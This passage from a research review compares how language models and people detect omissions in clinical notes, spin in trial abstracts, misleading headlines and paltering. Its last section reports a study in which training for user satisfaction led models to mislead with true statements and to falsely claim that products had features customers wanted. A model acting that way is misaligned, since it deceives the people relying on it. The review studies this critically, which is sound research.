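Reasoning closed about half of the gap between the ordinary prompt and asking for separate verdicts. Supplying the list of facts without requiring a verdict on each one closed about a third. With both reasoning and the list, a judge that gave one overall score still stayed below 0.70. This is the best evidence that checking each fact separately helps beyond the effect of the extra computing time and the list itself.

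The evidence for the optimised prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning budget, an ordinary completeness prompt had almost the same paired score (0.670 against 0.669). Nobody tested whether the ordinary prompt would also give repaired notes a perfect 10, which is what made the optimised prompt usable on single notes. The optimised prompt's advantage could therefore come mostly from reasoning, although Fox and colleagues present it as a second, independent demonstration that listing the facts restores detection.

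The researchers also ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning can't be switched off completely, and again found a large difference between error types. The ordinary completeness prompt scored 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions. But on single notes, Gemini flagged 19.9% of those with omissions and 2.1% of the repaired ones, while the GPT model with the same prompt had flagged 4.7% and 5.7%. When the researchers counted any Gemini score below 10 as a flag, detection rose to 44.9% and false alarms to 9.6%.

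An ordinary prompt can detect a useful share of omissions with a suitable model. The five-step procedure still improved detection when Gemini did the checking, but by less. On the held-out notes, the procedure caught 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for Gemini's ordinary prompt, both with 2.1% false alarms.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the 293 notes with omissions, the deleted fact still appears in full elsewhere in the note. For example, an abnormal finding may be missing from the examination section even though the doctor's conclusion refers to it. None of the methods worked on these notes. The five-step procedure flagged none of the 57, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

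It is debatable whether these should count as misses. Someone who reads the whole note can still learn the fact, so nothing has been omitted in the usual sense. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention is almost always under a different heading (55 of 61 cases across the full collection), where a doctor who consults only the relevant section won't see it. That is a real fault, but it is closer to misfiling than to omission. Excluding these 57 notes raises detection from 24.6% to 30.5% for the five-step procedure and from 36.9% to 44.1% for the single prompt.

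A harder test used 261 notes written by commercial products. An earlier audit had found an omission in 87 of them and no fault in the other 174. With their original flagging rules, both methods flagged far too many notes. The five-step procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, and the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the 174 notes were probably correct, because the share of notes in which the audit found something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on how strict the standard was.

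After the researchers reset its cut-off for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The best of the eight ordinary designs, with its original cut-off, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%. The single prompt was still better, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It detected only slightly more of the notes with omissions, although its lead in detection on the constructed notes had been large.

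### How often people notice omissions

Fox and colleagues did not test people. They tentatively suggest that the large difference in how often models miss added content and omissions is characteristic of machine judges, because human reviewers in published studies miss both at similar rates.

Fox and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of objective errors. Because the physicians did not have the source document beside them, their low score on objective errors is weak evidence of how well they would check a note against a transcript, the task in which the models did so well on added and altered content.

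In a small study in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinician co-authors reviewed model-written summaries of doctor's visits and hospital stays, with access to the full source. They highlighted important source sentences that a summary had left out, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took about 11 minutes per review. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%.

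Only 15.2% of the clinicians' highlights matched an omission in the reference labels, which came from GPT-5. Some of the rest may have been reasonable disagreements about what matters. When two clinicians independently labelled omissions in a sample of these documents, they didn't fully agree with each other (F1 scores of 0.72 for visits and 0.85 for hospital stays). The 50.4% therefore partly measures how closely the clinicians' judgments of importance matched GPT-5's labels.

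Without assistance, the clinicians in the study also removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences, which gives a rough figure for added content. This is close to the 50.4% of omissions they highlighted, but highlighting and rewriting are different activities, so the similarity may not support Fox and colleagues as much as it seems to. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, and rewriting a sentence doesn't show that the clinician had noticed an error in it.

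In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), twelve radiologists had an easier task. They looked for 64 planted errors in 100 Chinese emergency reports. A report describes what a scan shows and then gives an overall impression, so an omission can be a finding that appears in the description but not in the impression. The researchers also counted dropped words as omissions, such as "fracture" where the report should read "no fracture". A reader can find both kinds using only the report.

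| Reviewers | What they had | Omissions caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, patient messages | No source document | About 25% to 33% | About the same |
| Three clinicians, medical summaries | Full source | 50.4% | 47% of unsupported sentences removed or rewritten |
| Twelve radiologists, scan reports | The complete report | 61.8% (42% to 92% each) | 62.5% of wrongly inserted words |

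The radiologists detected omissions and insertions at almost the same rate (89 of 144 chances and 60 of 96). But the models that Shen and colleagues tested on the same reports didn't show their usual weakness on omissions either. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 caught three of 12 omissions and two of eight insertions, or 25% of each. After seeing six example reports, it caught all 12 omissions and four of the insertions. The samples are tiny, but these results suggest that this kind of omission is easier to detect. We therefore can't conclude from the radiologists' similar rates that people would avoid the models' weakness on clinical notes.

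Annotators in the Airbnb study were also not consistently worse at detecting omissions than untrue statements. They detected one kind of omission more often than untrue statements, and the other kind less often. These annotators, too, knew which kinds of fact to look for.

None of these studies found people to be much worse at detecting omissions than at detecting added or altered content, so it is plausible that this gap is smaller for people than for models. The studies don't show that people detect more omissions than models do. To test that, clinicians would have to review Fox and colleagues' notes alongside the transcripts, and judge the notes with added and altered content under the same conditions.

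The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the other 37 reviews by Bedi and colleagues, in which a model helped the clinicians. It rated every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covered it, then flagged those it rated important and missing. Its flags alone caught 56.7% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for the unaided clinicians, and 17.7% of the flags were correct, compared with 15.2% of the clinicians' highlights. The labels may have favoured the flags, because both came from GPT-5 models, so the two results are best treated as roughly equal.

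The clinicians and the model often found different omissions. In the assisted reviews, the clinicians caught another 22.3% that the model hadn't flagged, bringing the combined total to 79.0% with no increase in reviewing time. To catch more than that with flags alone, reviewers would have to reread much of the source. In tests, a later version of the system caught about 89% of omissions in summaries of doctor's visits by flagging 29% of the source sentences. For summaries of hospital stays, it had to flag 62% of them to catch a similar share.

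## True statements that mislead

A missing fact does the most harm when its absence leads readers to assume something false. For example, every sentence in the misleading bridge summary is true, but the summary mentions only the votes against the closure.

Writers can create a false impression with true statements through selection (which facts they include), emphasis (which facts get the most space) or framing (how they word a fact). Researchers have tested whether models recognise such texts as misleading when asked, and whether they interpret the facts soberly when nobody has warned them that the text might mislead. A model can be good at recognising misleading texts when asked and still be misled by them when it gets no warning.

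### One trial, two abstracts

The best evidence comes from spin in medical research. A clinical trial normally names in advance the main result it will be judged by, called the primary outcome. If that result isn't statistically significant, the abstract often stresses something else. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of abstracts for such trials contain spin.

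The paper prints one of these abstracts beside a neutral rewrite. The trial compared two drugs, A and B, in 400 women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed.

| | Abstract with spin | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | A "was as effective as" B (P = 0.43) | A "was not more effective than" B (P = 0.43) |
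| Time until treatment failed | Not mentioned | 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B; no significant difference |
| Deaths | Not mentioned | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Patients whose cancer shrank or stayed stable | 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B (P = 0.26) | Not mentioned |
| Length of response, patients who responded | 19.0 months with A, 10.8 with B | Not mentioned |
| Length of response, all patients | Significantly longer with A | Significantly longer with A |
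| Conclusion | A is at least as effective, with results slightly in its favour | A is not more effective |

Both versions give the same figures for the primary outcome. The disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with A, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher, so the trial could not establish which drug was better. "As effective as" and "not more effective than" frame that result differently. The abstract with spin also leaves out the deaths and includes a comparison of 19.0 with 10.8 months, which covers only the 17.5% of patients who responded, or about 70 women.

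Every number in the first version is correct, but its conclusion is debatable, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two drugs work equally well. Spin often combines facts with an overstated conclusion in this way. A careful reader can catch the overstatement by comparing the conclusion with the results, but can't learn about the deaths from the abstract alone.

### How far spin moves experts and models

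In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians who ran, published or reviewed research. They took 30 abstracts with spin, all from cancer trials without a significant primary result, and rewrote each one neutrally. Each clinician read one randomly chosen abstract, which had spin for half the clinicians and was neutral for the other half. The clinicians did not know what the study was testing.

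The main question was "Based on this abstract, do you think treatment A would be beneficial to patients?", with answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average answer of 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect on experts could be very small or about twice as large as measured.

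Spin also lowered the experts' rating of the trial's rigour, from 5.1 to 4.5. Some of them may have sensed a problem with the abstract and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

Yun and colleagues gave the same 60 abstracts and the same questions to 22 language models. These ranged from small open models to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and seven of them specialised in medicine. For each model, the team fitted a simple regression:

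score = β₀ + β₁ × spin

The variable *spin* is 1 for an abstract with spin and 0 for a neutral one. Because *spin* is the only variable, β₀ is the model's average score for neutral abstracts, and β₁ is how many points higher its average is for abstracts with spin. For the experts, β₀ is 2.9 and β₁ is 0.71.

All 22 models had a higher β₁ than the experts. The models' average difference between the two versions was 3.38 points, nearly five times the experts' and far above the top of the experts' confidence interval. The six models best at recognising spin were also generally more affected by it than the experts were.

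This is one of the better-matched comparisons of people and models, since both read the same texts and answered the same question without a warning. Some of the difference may not be a mistake, though Yun and colleagues suggest that it all is. The question has no right answer, because a drug that only equals an existing one may still benefit patients. The two versions also contain different facts, so a sensible reader could rate them somewhat differently. And a model that uses the whole scale will show a larger gap than an expert who rarely leaves the low end, even if both rank the abstracts in the same order.

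A gap of 3.38 points is still hard to justify when both versions report the same failed primary outcome. The most likely explanation is that the models largely accepted the authors' interpretation, while the experts discounted it.

People without that expertise are easier to sway. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports trials in which 900 members of an online health community, nearly all patients, read news stories about drugs. Readers of the stories with spin rated the drug's likely benefit 1.7 points higher for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for later randomised trials.

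Those effects are two to three times as large as the one found in experts, though smaller than the models' average. But the texts were different, and the neutral stories had added cautions, such as a note that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved. Part of the effect comes from these cautions rather than from removing spin. Other human evidence is scarce. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, found that only two of 35 reports had examined how spin affects readers.

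### Recognising spin when asked

In a separate test, Yun and colleagues asked the models directly whether each abstract contained spin. The prompt defined spin, gave examples such as stressing a secondary outcome, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. Half the abstracts had spin, so guessing would score 50%.

The team later repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research that contained spin. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

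| Models | Accuracy, 30 cancer pairs | Accuracy, 150 pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 71% or lower |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85% | 77% |
| Seven proprietary models, average | 75% | 67% |
| Eight general open models, average | 64% | 58% |
| Seven medical open models, average | 63% | 56% |
| **All 22 models, average** | **67%** | **60%** |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged about two of the 60 cancer abstracts. Some weaker models gave the same answer every time and so scored about 50%.

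The experts were tested for susceptibility to spin, but they weren't asked whether the abstract they read contained any. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 97%, and the study can't show whether models recognise spin better or worse than clinicians. It does show that a model can recognise spin when asked and still give a much more favourable view of the treatment when nobody mentions it.

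Claude's drop from 97% to 71% or lower also raises doubts about how well the first score would carry over to other abstracts. One possible reason for the drop is that GPT-4o left some spin in its rewrites, in which case a judge that correctly detected it would be marked wrong. Another is that the human-written neutral versions were unusually easy to recognise. Both of the examples that Yun and colleagues print conclude that the treatment "was not more effective", and a judge could learn to look for that wording. The cancer abstracts had also been available for a decade, so some models may have been trained on them.

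In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) obtained a similarly high score from GPT-4 Turbo on the 2014 abstracts. The prompt defined spin and listed its types. Over four runs on 60 abstracts, the model flagged every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged about 8% of the neutral ones, for an accuracy of 95.8%. This confirms that more than one model can sort these abstracts, but it is little evidence of how well models would do on other texts.

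Perlis then ran the model on 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 44.6% of them. If its detection and false-alarm rates were the same as on the test set, the true share would be about 40%. That is a big assumption, because the test set contained only trials with failed primary outcomes, while the journals also publish successful trials.

### Warning the model about spin

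Many models could recognise spin, so Yun and colleagues tried to make them use that ability when rating treatments. Some prompts included a label for whether the abstract contained spin, which was either the correct label or the model's own earlier verdict. With another prompt, the model had to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. All these prompts included an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin.

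The last column below gives GPT-4o Mini's ratings for one trial, which tested an addition to a standard cervical examination. The abstract with spin highlights a better detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results. The neutral version reports that the difference across all women was not significant.

| Prompt | Average effect of spin, 22 models | GPT-4o Mini's ratings, with spin and without |
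|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.38 | 7 and 3 |
| Model's own label supplied | 2.59 | 7 and 2 |
| Correct label supplied | 1.94 | 6 and 2 |
| Detect spin, then rate | 1.14 | 4 and 2 |
| *Experts, no warning* | *0.71* | |

Asking for both judgments at once reduced the effect by two thirds, but the models were still more affected than the experts, who had received no warning.

A model may have reduced the effect by following the instruction and taking a few points off any abstract labelled as spin, without weighing the evidence any better. A model that flagged spin everywhere could also shrink the gap by giving everything low ratings. Oddly, the models did better with their own fallible detection than with perfect labels, and the study doesn't establish why.

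The remedies were less reliable on the 150 pairs from other fields. Spin raised ratings by 1.99 points without a warning and by 1.05 with the correct label. Supplying the model's own label made no difference (2.00), and the combined prompt helped less than on the cancer abstracts.

Models' summaries can also retain spin. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts for a ten-year-old, then asked three models to rate the treatments from those summaries alone. Treatments scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, depending on which model did the rating. Such a summary can be faithful to its source and still mislead, because the source is misleading. However, no people read these summaries, and the three rating models were themselves sensitive to spin.

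### Are newer models less affected?

The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published replication with current models. Two studies from 2026 address parts of the problem, but they also used older models.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked the more factual question of whether a cancer trial had met its primary outcome. OpenAI's o1 answered correctly for 92% of 250 trials when given only the abstract's conclusion, and for 97% when given the whole abstract.

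o1 judged ten trials successful when it read only the conclusion, but not when it read the full abstract. Six of these conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one stressed a subgroup, and one didn't distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. The other two were accurate, but o1 assumed that the better treatment was the new one when it was the comparison.

This study allows a rough comparison with people. Two of the researchers labelled the trials independently and disagreed on seven, all because of simple mistakes. That implies three or four errors each, compared with about seven for o1. The comparison favours the researchers, because their agreed verdicts became the reference labels and they looked up the full publication when an abstract was unclear. Still, o1 could clearly find a failed primary outcome in an abstract. If the same holds for the stronger models that Yun and colleagues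 tested, those models probably noticed the result but gave it too little weight.

In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) studied outcome switching, in which a paper reports a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. They tested whether small open models could tell if two descriptions referred to the same outcome. For example, "pain" does not fully match "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together reached 90% accuracy, but answering "different" every time would have scored about 79%. The study had no human baseline, and the researchers leave larger models to future work.

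### Misleading headlines

A headline is easier to study than an abstract because the article beneath it can serve as the source. In *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models*, Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024) collected 60 headlines with their articles. Three annotators judged whether each headline was misleading, and ChatGPT-4 did the same using the relevant article text.

One headline linked hot tea to cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers call it misleading because the article attributes the risk to any very hot drink, so a reader might switch from tea to equally hot coffee. Others could reasonably accept the headline, since the study in the article was about tea.

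The annotators split on 19 of the 60 headlines. ChatGPT-4 flagged more headlines as more annotators objected to them:

| Annotators who called the headline misleading | Headlines | Flagged by ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| One of three | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Two of three | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| All three | 18 | 15 (83%) |

Rony and colleagues report an accuracy of 88%, but the counts give lower figures. They treat a headline as misleading if even one annotator objected. ChatGPT-4 was right on 42 of 60 headlines (70%) under that rule, and on 48 (80%) by majority vote.

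The counts also allow a fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't make. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on 78.9% of the headlines, and ChatGPT-4 would agree with a randomly chosen annotator on 78.3%. On this small set, the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Whoever selected a headline also supplied one of its three labels, so the human judgments weren't all made blind.

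Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on Chinese headlines. They wrote several versions of each headline about the same event, and the judges rated how misleading each one was from 1 to 5. Replacing a neutral verb with a negative one raised the ratings by these amounts:

| Judge | Increase in rating |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 1.06 |
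| Dots3-note-preview | 0.85 |
| 20 people | 0.76 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | 0.70 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.33 |

The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 1.18 for people, which includes the figures for three of the four models and narrowly excludes LongCat's. People rated only real events, while the models' figures also include invented ones. Zhou and Zhang rightly decline to claim that people and models are equivalent.

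They describe the increase as a weakness of the models, but rating a loaded headline as more misleading could equally be a sign of good judgment. Their severity test is better evidence that wording sways the models. When a headline used emotional wording and an approximate number, the models rated the event itself 0.65 to 0.88 points more severe. Giving the models the article as well reduced this effect by 54% to 80%. The human comparison covered only how misleading the headlines were, so it is unknown whether the same wording affects people's view of an event more or less than it affects the models' ratings.

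### When readers disagree about what a text implies

Any accuracy score for misleading text, such as the headline about tea, has a problem because annotators may all read carefully and still draw different conclusions about what the text implies. A missed wrong word, by contrast, is a mistake that a more careful reader could correct.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, measured this kind of disagreement in a simpler setting. They asked 51 annotators whether the user wanted information, guidance, or acknowledgement of a feeling in each of 30 short messages to a chatbot. "I don't know how to start this assignment", for instance, implies a request for guidance. The researchers had written the messages to fit the three categories, yet kappa was only 0.41, and two annotators chose the same category 61% of the time. On the median message, 72% of annotators chose the most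 common answer, compared with 43% on the most divided message.

GPT-4o matched the most common answer among 51 people on 26 of the 30 messages, or 87%. A typical annotator would match it on roughly 72%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the messages better than people did, because a judge can match a group's most common answer more often than most of its members do. The messages also weren't misleading, so the study only indicates how much people differ over implied meaning.

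Such disagreement limits the score that even an ideal judge can reach, so a low score may reflect which annotators happened to label the text. Suppose a headline would mislead 30% of readers. If three annotators vote, the majority will call it misleading about 22% of the time. If one objection is enough, as in Rony and colleagues' study, the label will be "misleading" about 66% of the time. Even a judge given the 30% figure would average at most about 78% accuracy on such headlines under majority voting and 66% when one objection is enough.

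Annotators agree even less on paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an adviser might say "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and leave out the high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 people across two studies to identify paltering and three other evasive habits, including vague wording and unsupported claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.03 and 0.18, barely above chance.

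OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the majority on 70% to 90% of items, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.80. When at least 80% of people agreed, it matched them every time. As with the headlines, its apparent errors were concentrated on items where people were divided. On those items, the data can't show whether the model or the majority judged better.

In their 2014 experiment on spin, Boutron, Altman and colleagues measured what each group of readers concluded from its version of an abstract, so they didn't need anyone to agree that the abstract was misleading. The same design would work for headlines or summaries, and a model could then try to predict which version would change readers' beliefs.

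### Half-truths and preference ratings

A half-truth misleads by leaving out context, so a judge usually needs other sources to recognise it. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports from the time show that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings.

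Their detector retrieves such reports and has a language model write down what the article omits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, use a similar approach, and Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, add a step that infers what a claim is meant to suggest. All three papers report gains over earlier detectors, but their results don't show how well people would do with the same evidence. No study seems to have directly compared people and language models on half-truths or on selective quotation. Zhang, Wan and Bansal's summaries made of copied sentences have human labels but no separate score for human performance.

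Evidence about preference raters is also indirect. Liang and colleagues studied models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They report that paltering, or misleading with true statements, became both more frequent and more harmful. In their shopping scenarios, training for immediate user satisfaction also made one model more likely to claim that a product had the feature a customer wanted. These claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the product lacked it.

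These results suggest that ratings based on immediate satisfaction can reward misleading answers. Shoppers in the scenarios could see only the price, so the results don't show that raters would overlook a misleading answer if they could check it. The claims about features were also false or unsupported, rather than true facts selected in a misleading way. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would give raters the source and two answers, both accurate sentence by sentence but only one misleading, and count how often they chose the honest one.
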